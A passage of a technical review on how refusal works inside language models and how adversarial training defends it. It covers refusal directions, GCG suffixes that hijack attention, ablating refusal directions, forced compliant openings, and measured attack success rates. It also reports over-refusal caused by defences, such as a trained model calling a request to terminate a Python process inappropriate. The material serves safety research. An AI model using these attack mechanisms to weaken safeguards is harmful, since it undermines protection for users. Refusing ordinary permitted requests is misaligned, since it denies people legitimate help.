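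Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the template tokens after the request reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen 2. They then looked at harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused. At the last token of the request, the hidden states for these cases mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model refused.

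That grouping is a correlation, so the team also tested an intervention. They computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the template. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests caused refusals at rates of up to 94%, and adding the refusal direction caused them at rates of up to 100%. This does not show that the two directions have different roles, since a model might refuse because it treats the request as harmful or because something triggers the refusal directly.

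Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. As expected, when the request was harmless, adding the refusal direction favoured "No", while adding the harmfulness direction favoured "Certainly". When the request was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These differences suggest that the two directions represent different things.

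The experiment partly answers the question Arditi and colleagues left open. Their direction, which they also read from the template tokens, probably has more to do with declining than with judging a request harmful. The experiment does not show how much a model normally relies on the harmfulness signal when it refuses. On Llama 2 and Qwen 2, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction.

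GCG triggers and handwritten jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. A classifier based on the harmfulness signal still flagged between 91% and 100% of the successful GCG prompts, but only 42% to 75% of the successful persuasion prompts, some of which lowered the harmfulness signal itself.

IRIS computes its penalty at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. Huang and colleagues observed that successful triggers made the model's internal representations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones at that position. This might mean only that the model was about to answer both kinds of request, and it may still have represented the harmful ones as harmful.

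Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on between 50 and 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The refusal signal also changed little, and the models' hidden states still resembled those of a refusal even when they complied. A strong refusal signal therefore does not guarantee that a model will refuse, which fits poorly with an account in which one direction alone determines refusal. Fine-tuning may have changed how later processing uses the signal.

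### Several refusal directions

The difference between two averages gives only one direction for each layer and token, so this method would miss any others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by gradient descent instead. Their loss is low when removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged.

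They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given $N$ perpendicular directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$, they define a refusal cone as

$$\mathcal{R}_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}\setminus\{0\},$$

which contains every mixture of the $N$ directions with no negative weights. They trained the cone so that any direction in it would control refusal, and checked by sampling 256 directions from each one. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters, they found cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions grew, though this decline was slower in the larger Qwen models.

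The directions in a cone could still be different ways of disturbing a single mechanism, even if they are perpendicular. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because each layer transforms the hidden states nonlinearly. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either one left the strength of the other unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition, and removing any of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original refusal direction.

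These results come from interventions, but a search can find directions that a model never uses in ordinary operation. Wollschläger and colleagues tested for this by using GCG to search for triggers that suppress one of the independent directions. The triggers weakened it and succeeded 36% of the time. The loss also included the usual compliant target, and the paper gives no success rate for plain GCG in the same setting, so the 36% may not be due to the suppression. The test does show that text can affect the direction. The directions may also be less varied than their number suggests, because the search for them used the same example answers throughout, which the team had generated by removing the original refusal direction.

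Using more directions does not necessarily make refusal more robust. Suppose refusal uses five directions and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of suppressing each one. If losing any one direction is enough to stop the model refusing, the attacker succeeds 83% of the time. If any one direction is enough to make the model refuse, the attacker must suppress all five and succeeds 0.2% of the time. A cone in which removing any single direction produces harmful answers is closer to the first case. The results from Gemma 2 2B fall between the two, because removing one direction was only partly effective.

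*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tries to train more robust refusal and reports several directions that can each induce refusal on their own. Three of them, added one at a time, each reduced the compliance rate to below 10%. Another version of the training also produced several directions, but the attack success rate rose steadily from 0% to 97% as the researchers removed them, which indicates that these directions did not work independently.

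Other work suggests that different directions can lead to the same decision. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted separate directions for different kinds of refusal and found that adding any of them raised the refusal rate in much the same way, but changed the style of the refusal. The directions could all feed into a decision that the model makes in one place.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) disagrees more sharply with the single-direction account. It examined small models after an attacker had forced a compliant opening. In Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a classifier that used the whole hidden state predicted refusal better than any single direction. Under a strong version of the attack, adding the refusal direction restored no refusals at any strength. The study also found no direction, layer or attention head whose removal selectively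 eliminated refusal.

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers look for directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in Qwen 2.5 models, most directions computed from averages had too many side effects to be useful, but directions found by gradient descent worked. The failure of one method is therefore weak evidence that no usable direction exists. The forced opening also matters, because a direction that controls the initial decision to refuse may have little influence once the model has begun to comply. Arditi and colleagues changed hidden states earlier, before the model had committed to an answer.

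### How triggers capture attention

Arditi and colleagues studied how a string of mostly meaningless tokens can weaken refusal. On 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, they compared one successful trigger with random strings of the same length. The refusal signal stayed strong with the random strings, but the trigger reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. With the trigger present, the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction drew less on the request and more on the trigger. This evidence is correlational and covers only one trigger on one model.

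Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, each time for a single request, and selected 1,000 successful attacks that used the resulting triggers. They then blocked the model's attention from particular later tokens back to the trigger. Nearly every attack failed when they blocked attention from the template tokens before the reply, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked it from other tokens.

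They also tried the reverse, using 300 pairs of a failed and a successful attack on the same request. When they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Together, the two experiments show that these triggers work mainly by affecting a few tokens just before the reply, close to where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal.

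Ben-Tov and colleagues also forced the compliant opening themselves and blocked the same attention again. For most triggers, the block still made more than 60% of the attacks fail. It should have made little difference if the trigger only had to produce that opening, so the trigger's effect on the template tokens must also help the model continue its harmful answer.

To measure how strongly a trigger captures attention, the team split the attention output $a$ at the last template token into contributions from different parts of the prompt. If $a_T$ is the contribution from the trigger, its dominance is

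$$D_T=\frac{a_T^{\top}a}{\lVert a\rVert^2},$$

and the scores for all parts of the prompt add up to 1. GCG triggers scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. The contribution from the harmful request almost disappeared.

Triggers with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 triggers in the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern persisted among only the prompts that the model had refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of a successful attack. Much of the variation between triggers remains unexplained.

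Ben-Tov and colleagues ran two further tests in which they changed dominance and measured the effect. In the first, they added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention to the trigger, with no refusal penalty. The share of requests on which an average trigger worked rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma 2, from 2% to 9% on Llama 3.1 and from 35% to 39% on Qwen 2.5. In the second, they weakened the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens. Attack success fell from 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the model, and scores on tests of general ability fell by about two points. The triggers in this test came from ordinary GCG, and an attacker who knew about the change might find triggers that get around it.

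These results may explain why a penalty on hidden states at the end of the prompt can help a search. Those states determine much of how the reply begins, and a trigger placed just before them can outweigh the harmful request's influence on them. It is unclear whether IRIS triggers work this way, because Ben-Tov and colleagues did not test them.

### Refusal in models without attention

If refusal depended on attention, a model without attention might not have a refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Such a model updates a running summary of the text with each new token instead of directly accessing earlier tokens. They also tested RWKV-6, a recurrent model without attention, and Zamba2-7B, which combines state-space layers with some attention.

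Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether a refusal direction from an ordinary transformer would work in these models. Two models' hidden states don't share coordinates, so they ran the same prompts through both and computed the rotation that best aligned the two sets of hidden states. They rotated the transformer's refusal direction into the other model and removed it there. As a control, they did the same with a random direction. In Zamba2, they tested the attention layers and the state-space layers separately. The table shows, for directions taken from Llama 3.1, the share of harmful requests that produced a reply Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe.

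| Model | Unchanged | Transferred direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing the transferred direction worked about as well as removing the model's own, which brought unsafe replies to 41.5%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The RWKV-6 result is weaker because removing a random direction brought unsafe replies to 32.3%, and much of that model's refusal seems vulnerable to disturbance in general. In Zamba2's attention layers, the effect was too small to be conclusive.

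The experiment is good evidence that a refusal direction can exist without attention, but the claim that the models share one representation of refusal needs more support. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation, unlike a more flexible map, cannot create a refusal direction in the second model. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a rotation can turn any single direction onto any other, and they fitted their rotation to a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. If harmfulness is the biggest difference between those prompts in both models, the best-fitting rotation will tend to line up the two refusal directions even if the models have little else in common.

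Their controls partly answer this objection. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, a harm detector transferred from the transformer did worse than chance. When they left out a category of harm, the transferred detector scored 0.75 on that category and the model's own detector scored 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two detectors' scores were also correlated across eight categories, which suggests that the models organise harmful requests in similar ways. But this evidence is about detecting harm, and Zhao and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the same holds for refusing.

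One direction did not control every refusal in Falcon-Mamba either. When Bosco and Srinivasan strengthened the direction on prompts that a detector had flagged as harmful, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 5% for prompts that dictate how the reply should begin, but only from 81.5% to 30% for role-play prompts. GCG triggers succeeded on 22% of requests to the unprotected model. Falcon-Mamba has no attention layers, so at least some triggers must work by something other than attention capture.

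### Whether refusal is brittle because it is simple

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the simplicity of refusal raises concerns about its robustness. Their experiments fully support this for an attacker who has a model's weights and can change its hidden states. An attacker who can only send text has a harder problem, because there may be no trigger with the same effect. Cakar and colleagues' triggers, for example, produced far fewer harmful answers than removing the refusal direction did.

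A single controlling direction also cannot explain brittleness by itself, because such directions are common. Researchers have found them for truth, sentiment and the language of a text, among other things. Refusal seems to be vulnerable because little else prevents a harmful answer. In the models tested, the abilities needed for a harmful answer remain intact, the harmfulness signal does not reliably stop the model, and with ordinary safety training, a compliant opening is usually followed by more compliance. A more complicated refusal mechanism could be just as brittle if these conditions stayed the same.

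The evidence for this account is strongest in small open models. Researchers removed refusal directions in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The experiments on refusal cones used models with up to 14 billion, and those on separate signals and attention capture used models with up to 8 billion. Within that range, changing a few directions, or a few tokens at the start of the reply, can undo most refusals. The results conflict on how many mechanisms are involved.

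Nearly all of this is unknown for frontier models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to larger models or to proprietary ones, whose hidden states outsiders cannot inspect. Triggers found on Llama 3 have worked on some closed models, which suggests that those models share some weakness with it but does not show what the weakness is. Larger Qwen models support refusal cones with more dimensions, so scale could help or hurt defenders, depending on whether the remaining directions can still produce refusals when others are removed. Developers could test this by removing refusal directions from their own models and counting the harmful answers. They would need to keep the usual system prompt in place, since in Llama 2 70B the rate of harmful answers after removal was 63% without the prompt and 4% with it.

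## Adversarial training of refusals

Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly. Adversarial training also teaches it to refuse under attack, by attacking it during training. Researchers first used this method to make image classifiers keep giving the right label when someone made small changes to an image. Unlike a classifier, which has one right label for each image, a chat model has many possible harmful answers and many possible refusals, and results depend on which of these the training covers.

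### The min-max objective

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state the general aim as a min-max problem. For $N$ harmful requests, it amounts to

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{\tilde x\in A_i}\;P_\theta(\text{harmful help}\mid\tilde x).$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of altered versions of the $i$-th request that the attacker could send, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ helps with the original request when given the altered version $\tilde x$. The inner maximum is the success rate of the attacker's best alteration. The outer minimum is over the weights, so training tries to make even the best alteration fail.

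Nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to the input or the hidden states that makes a harmful answer likely. The outer step holds that change fixed and updates the weights so that the model refuses despite it. The next round has to search again because the update may change which attack works best. For example, if three attacks succeed 60%, 10% and 2% of the time, and an update cuts the first to 5%, the second becomes the strongest.

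Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use an outer loss with the three usual terms. Leaving out the weights on the first two, it is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\mu\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid b)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid b)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change found by the inner search, $b$ is an ordinary request and $\theta_0$ are the weights before training. The away term makes the harmful answer less likely, and the toward term makes a refusal more likely. The retention term keeps replies to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

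The away term is the attacker's target loss with its sign reversed, and the toward term rewards the refusals that a refusal penalty punishes. In Hu and colleagues' objective, the inner search maximises the same two terms that the outer update minimises, so their training, as written, already uses an attacker with a refusal penalty. But the penalty covers only one refusal text for each example, and it has the form $\log q$, which guides a search poorly while the model is almost certain to refuse.

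Like reversed cross-entropy in an attack, the away term has no lower bound, so updates can keep making a harmful answer less likely long after the model has stopped giving it. The retention term is the main limit on this, but it covers ordinary requests, so it does little to control what the model writes when the prompt contains a harmful request.

### Where the inner attack acts

R2D2, an early defence that Mazeika and colleagues introduced with HarmBench in 2024, trains a model on optimised adversarial prompts. An attacker could send such prompts, but finding each one requires a slow search over discrete tokens, and training needs new prompts as the model changes.

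*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) moved the inner attack to the input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token. An embedding can change by any small amount, so the search can follow the gradient directly instead of testing token swaps. Hu and colleagues describe this as orders of magnitude more efficient than a discrete search.

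An unrestricted search over the embeddings would include every possible token substitution at those positions, because each token's embedding is a point it can reach. The worst case in that search space would therefore be at least as bad as the worst substitution. In practice this guarantees little, because the search takes a limited number of gradient steps and may miss the worst case. The search also starts from the requests in the training set, so it doesn't test requests worded differently.

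Latent adversarial training (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) changes the model's hidden states. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) combines discrete and continuous attacks.

Hu and colleagues tested models trained in these ways on 100 JailbreakBench requests, with a StrongREJECT judge. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly garbled versions of each request. Inpainting uses prompts written by a diffusion language model. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one attack in the full set of five worked. The last column is the share of the safe requests in XSTest that the model answered. XSTest tests for over-refusal, which means refusing requests that look harmful but are harmless.

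| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |

The continuous row is for Hu and colleagues' modified version of the 2024 method. All three methods nearly stopped GCG and Best-of-N, so training on embeddings or hidden states carries over to attacks on text. None of them did much against Inpainting, whose prompts read more like ordinary language. All three also raised the refusal rate on safe requests by about 20 percentage points. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than 3 points, so a test of that kind would not have revealed the over-refusal.

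Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ran different tests on the latent method. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reduced the success rate of GCG from 24% to 2% and of forced harmful openings from 86.8% to zero. But when they removed the refusal direction from the trained model, the model still gave harmful answers to 91.0% of requests, compared with 92.5% before training. It had learned to withstand the changes the inner search found, but its refusals still depended on the same kind of direction. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 60.4%.

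Continuous training may have changed the model more. Xie and colleagues took the refusal direction of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and removed it from the continuously trained version. This attack succeeded on 0.6% of requests, compared with 90.4% on the original. They give no result for a direction recomputed on the trained model, so its refusals may now depend on a different direction.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

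The IRIS penalty is lowest when the hidden states have no component along the refusal direction. A defender can delete that component during training, without searching for an attack, and teach the model to refuse anyway. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) introduced this idea, recomputing the direction as training proceeds.

Xie and colleagues use a fixed direction in their method, DeepRefusal. They compute it once, using Arditi and colleagues' procedure, and then remove it at random places in the model. For layer $l$ and token $t$, the hidden state becomes

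$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\;\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}h),$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Both must be 1 for the removal to happen, so at $p=0.5$ the direction is missing from about a quarter of the places where it could act. The model then trains to produce a refusal in this damaged state. Some examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to refuse from there.

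The method applies random damage instead of searching for the worst-case attack (the inner maximum), so it takes little compute. Training took about 45 minutes on one graphics card, using 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary ones and 500 harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

Xie and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which shows what each protects against. The figures are attack success rates. CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task.

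| Training | GCG | Forced harmful opening | Direction removed | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24% | 86.8% | 92.5% | 87.1% |
| Refusal examples only | 62% | 82.7% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| With harmful openings | 50% | 3.0% | 77.7% | 46.7% |
| With direction removal | 50% | 83.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Each ingredient protected against the attack it imitated but gave almost no protection against the attack the other imitated. GCG still succeeded half the time against a model trained with either one alone, and failed only when the training included both. This is probably because a trigger can work by weakening the refusal signal or by forcing an opening that the model then continues, so blocking one route leaves the other open. Adding refusal examples alone seems to have made GCG more successful, with an average success rate of 62%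 over three random seeds.

As $p$ rose from 0 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, GCG's success rate fell from 50% to 34%, 22% and 2%. Over-refusal rose from 20.0% to 28.5% over the same range, and to 49.5% when the direction was always removed. Only $p$ changed between these runs, so they are good evidence that removing the direction causes both the protection and some of the over-refusal.

The results on other models were less uniform. GCG's success rate fell from 34% to 6% on Llama 2, from 82% to 8% on Mistral and from 46% to zero on Gemma, but CodeAttack still worked on 73.5% of requests to the trained Mistral. On the trained Llama 2, removing the original model's refusal direction had no effect, but removing a direction recomputed on the trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time. Training had moved some of the refusal to a different direction, which an attacker with the weights could find.

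On Llama 3, neither recomputing the direction nor using the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues' method finds helped the attacker. The independent directions produced harmful answers to 46.8% of requests on the original model and none on the trained one. This suggests that the Llama 3 model learned something broader than how to keep refusing when one direction is removed.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the refusal direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do, but found the recomputed directions unstable. Against the resulting model, GCG succeeded on 14% of requests, and removing the refusal direction succeeded on 75.8%. Their variant uses only one element of Yu and colleagues' method, so these results are weak evidence about how well the original works.

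They describe the loss of ability as minimal, which fits Llama 3's scores on MMLU (63.8 to 63.6) and school mathematics (75.4 to 72.4). The loss was larger on MT-bench, which rates the quality of open-ended replies out of ten. Scores fell on all four models, including from 6.89 to 5.94 on Llama 3. Training on the refusal examples alone caused most of this fall, so it probably comes more from the training data than from removing the direction.

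### Widening the set of training prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training has concentrated on finding the worst change to each training prompt and neglected how few training prompts there are. A model might withstand an optimised trigger and still answer the same request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. They use "model-specific" for prompts that exploit one model's quirks, including GCG's triggers, and "data-specific" for prompts that would naturally precede a harmful answer in ordinary text. Data-specific prompts tend to work on many models.

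Hu and colleagues find such prompts by starting from a harmful answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it cannot easily produce a prompt to fit a given answer. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so they give it the answer and have it write the prompt. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set. For each behaviour, they kept the 16 prompts that drew the most harmful replies from the model they were about to train, then ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600. They call the method Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT).

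With DAT, the share of requests broken by at least one attack fell to 36% on Llama 3, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. Nearly all of the improvement was against the Inpainting attack, which succeeded 32% of the time on Llama 3 and 14% on Qwen. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded slightly more often after DAT (8%) than after continuous training (4%). The Llama model answered 46.4% of the safe requests, the same as after continuous training.

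Inpainting uses the same kind of diffusion model that generated the training prompts, so the test favours DAT. The models had not simply memorised the prompts, because the test used other requests. Past-tense rewording and translation would have tested the argument more independently, but Hu and colleagues' comparison includes neither.

Hu and colleagues' ablations suggest that both parts of the method matter. After training on the diffusion prompts without the embedding attack, Inpainting succeeded 23% of the time and Best-of-N 88% of the time, almost the reverse of the results from continuous training. The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. In models matched for over-refusal, Inpainting succeeded 22% of the time after training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, and 61% after training on the 16 least effective. Training on even one effective prompt per behaviour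 did better than training on 16 ineffective ones, with Inpainting succeeding 54% of the time.

They also offer a theorem. Let $\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}$ be the average worst-case loss over real prompts that lead to harmful answers, and $\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. Then

$$|\mathcal R_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where every loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from real ones, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Two averages of numbers between $-M$ and $M$ can never differ by more than $2M$, so the theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is well below 1. Hu and colleagues assume this and do not measure it.

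The method also departs from the theorem's conditions, so the evidence for DAT is experimental. Keeping only the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution that the theorem describes, and the ablation shows that this selection is important to the result. The away term is unbounded unless training clips it, and Hu and colleagues removed the original continuous method's loss thresholds because robustness improved without them.

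### Correcting an unsafe continuation

DAT chooses better prompts but still trains on fixed replies. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ask whether a model trained this way has learned to stop a harmful answer or only to open with a refusal. They distinguish safe entry (starting with a refusal) from recovery (refusing after a compliant opening). The recovery probability $r(\tilde x,w)$ is the chance that the model goes on to refuse after opening with $w$.

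A loss on fixed replies measures the model's behaviour only along those replies. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models could have the same training loss even if one always recovers from some other compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour after each opening is independent of its behaviour after every other. Real networks share weights across openings, so training on one may well help with another, and the proof leaves open whether training produces recovery from openings outside the training replies.

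Their alternative, Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), trains on the replies that the model itself writes under attack. A copy of the model called the student receives the attacked request and writes a reply. A frozen copy, the teacher, receives the original request without the attack, followed by the student's partial reply, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the student has begun to comply, the teacher can still favour a continuation that turns back. The student then trains to match the teacher, by minimising

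$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

at each position, where $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $v$. Only replies that a judge rates as harmful contribute. For Llama, an added instruction also tells the teacher that the request is harmful. A benign anchor, playing the part of the retention term, applies the same loss to the student's replies to ordinary requests.

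Let $\mathcal K(w)$ be the sum of these differences over the rest of the reply, averaged over the student's possible continuations. The student's and teacher's recovery probabilities then differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathcal K(w)/2}$. If $\mathcal K(w)$ is 0.02 and the teacher recovers 90% of the time, the student recovers at least 80% of the time. When $\mathcal K(w)$ is 2, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. A 256-token reply reaches 2 with an average difference of 0.008 per token, so the bound is useful at that length only if the average difference is smaller. The training loss simplifies $\mathcal K(w)$ in several ways, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues present the loss as an approximation.

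They tested their own models and Hu and colleagues' released DAT models under the same conditions, on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests as Hu and colleagues:

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request, 1,000 tries | Inpainting | Any attack | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 91% | 92% | 99% | 29% | 98% | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen, DAT | 6% | 35% | 1% | 1% | 11% | 44% | 50.0% |
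| Qwen, ASD | 0% | 3% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 59% | 70% | 100% | 37% | 99% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama, DAT | 2% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 47% | 42.4% |
| Llama, ASD | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 8% | 44.0% |

The Llama comparison is more convincing on robustness because the two defended models answered similar shares of the safe requests. On Qwen, ASD also refused many more safe requests than DAT, and a model can lower every attack success rate by refusing more often. In an extreme case from Akhondzadeh and colleagues' ablations, after one round on Llama without the benign anchor, all the attacks together succeeded on 1% of requests, but the model answered none of the safe ones.

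The 8% for Llama is probably somewhat optimistic, because Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran ten rounds of training and reported the seventh, which had the lowest score on the test requests. The ninth and tenth rounds scored 14% and 16%. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The DAT rows show how much a defence's measured strength can depend on how testers implement an attack. Hu and colleagues reported that PAIR never succeeded on their Qwen model, but the new test found a 35% success rate. This raised the rate at which at least one attack succeeded from 18% to 44%. PAIR also succeeded about twice as often on the two original models as in Hu and colleagues' tests, so the new version is a stronger attack. Most of the other results on the DAT models were within a few percentage points of theirs.

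### Template refusals

DAT seems to have taught its models to repeat one refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies from each model to plain harmful requests. On Qwen, 99.66% of the DAT model's replies were identical, while nearly all of the ASD model's replies differed from one another.

They also measured how training changed the log-probability (natural log) of fixed texts, per token and relative to the original model. In the DAT version of Qwen, the log-probability of the model's own stock refusal rose by 4.0. It fell by 45.5 for ordinary refusals and by 105.8 for harmful answers, making harmful answers about $10^{46}$ times less likely per token. The ASD model's changes were all below 2, and every type of refusal became more likely.

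A fall of that size cannot make the model any safer in practice, since the answers were already extremely rare long before then. An away term with no lower limit would be expected to cause such a fall, though the experiment does not isolate the cause. The fall may also explain why the DAT models usually stopped early or repeated a token endlessly when Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced them to begin with a few tokens of a harmful answer. The defence held in the sense that such replies are useless to an attacker, but the models had not recovered a refusal.

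On Qwen, ASD did better on this test. With eight forced tokens, the DAT model never refused directly, while the ASD model still often did. The results on Llama do not support the same conclusion. After eight forced tokens, both models complied 9% of the time, and the DAT model refused explicitly more often (16% of the time, compared with 6% for ASD). The clearest evidence of recovery with ASD therefore comes from Qwen, although the Llama results are the fairest evidence of its robustness.

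Over-refusal remains the main drawback. The ASD version of Qwen refused 68% of safe requests that use a word like "kill" in a harmless sense, compared with 8% for the original. When asked how to terminate a Python process, it called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. Its MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point.

The method also needs many attack attempts, about 228,000 per round and over a million across the five rounds on Qwen. It made few weight updates by comparison, with 13 in the first round. Training has to repeat the search because the most successful attack can change after a round. GCG produced 13,282 of the 32,894 successful attempts against the original Qwen, more than any other attack. After one round, GCG produced only 170 of the 2,986 successes, while Inpainting produced 2,290. By the fifth search, only 11 attempts succeeded.

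### Attack outputs as preference data

An attack can also supply training data without a min-max loop. Preference optimisation compares a better reply with a worse one, which a well-trained model rarely writes. *From Threat to Tool* (Chae, Jin and Kim, 2025) gets the worse reply by attacking the model. Its method, Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection (RAAI), monitors the probability of refusal words as the model writes a reply and intervenes when a refusal looks likely. Training then uses the resulting harmful answer as the rejected reply and a normal refusal as the chosen one.

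They train on these pairs with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x)-\tfrac{\beta}{T'}\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x)-\gamma\Big),$$

where $T$ and $T'$ are the lengths of the two replies, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The loss contains a toward and an away term, but it flattens out once the refusal is sufficiently more likely than the harmful answer. Updates then have little reason to push the harmful answer down further, unlike with a plain away term.

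After training on pairs from 2,000 harmful prompts, Alpaca, an older model, gave harmful answers to 15% of JailbreakBench requests, down from 52%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct to 22%, down from 44%. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests changed by at most 0.2 points, but this does not rule out over-refusal. Chae and colleagues left out Llama and Qwen because they were already too well trained to show much benefit.

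The effect of training depended heavily on the source of the rejected replies. When they came from another attack, which often produced broken sentences, Mistral gave harmful answers to 50% of the JailbreakBench requests after training, more than before. Fluent harmful answers seem to be better training examples, perhaps because they look more like what the model would write.

Chae and colleagues describe the result as greater robustness, but their tests after training appear to use plain requests. They show that attack outputs can replace human-labelled data for ordinary safety fine-tuning, but not that the trained model withstands RAAI or any other attack. Their method also doesn't include attacking the updated model to find out which attacks still work.

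### Protection against attacks outside the training

Protection carries over best between attacks that work in similar ways. Training against embedding changes helped against garbled text and against GCG, which is also a gradient search for a particular opening, but did little against fluent prompts from a diffusion model. DAT trained on such prompts and, in the later tests, was weakest against PAIR, an attack it had not trained on. ASD trained on every type of attack in its own tests, except that its training on Qwen left out repeated sampling of the plain request. Those tests therefore mainly measure protection on new requests and are little guide to protection against new attacks. Testing on an attack left out of training would be more informative.

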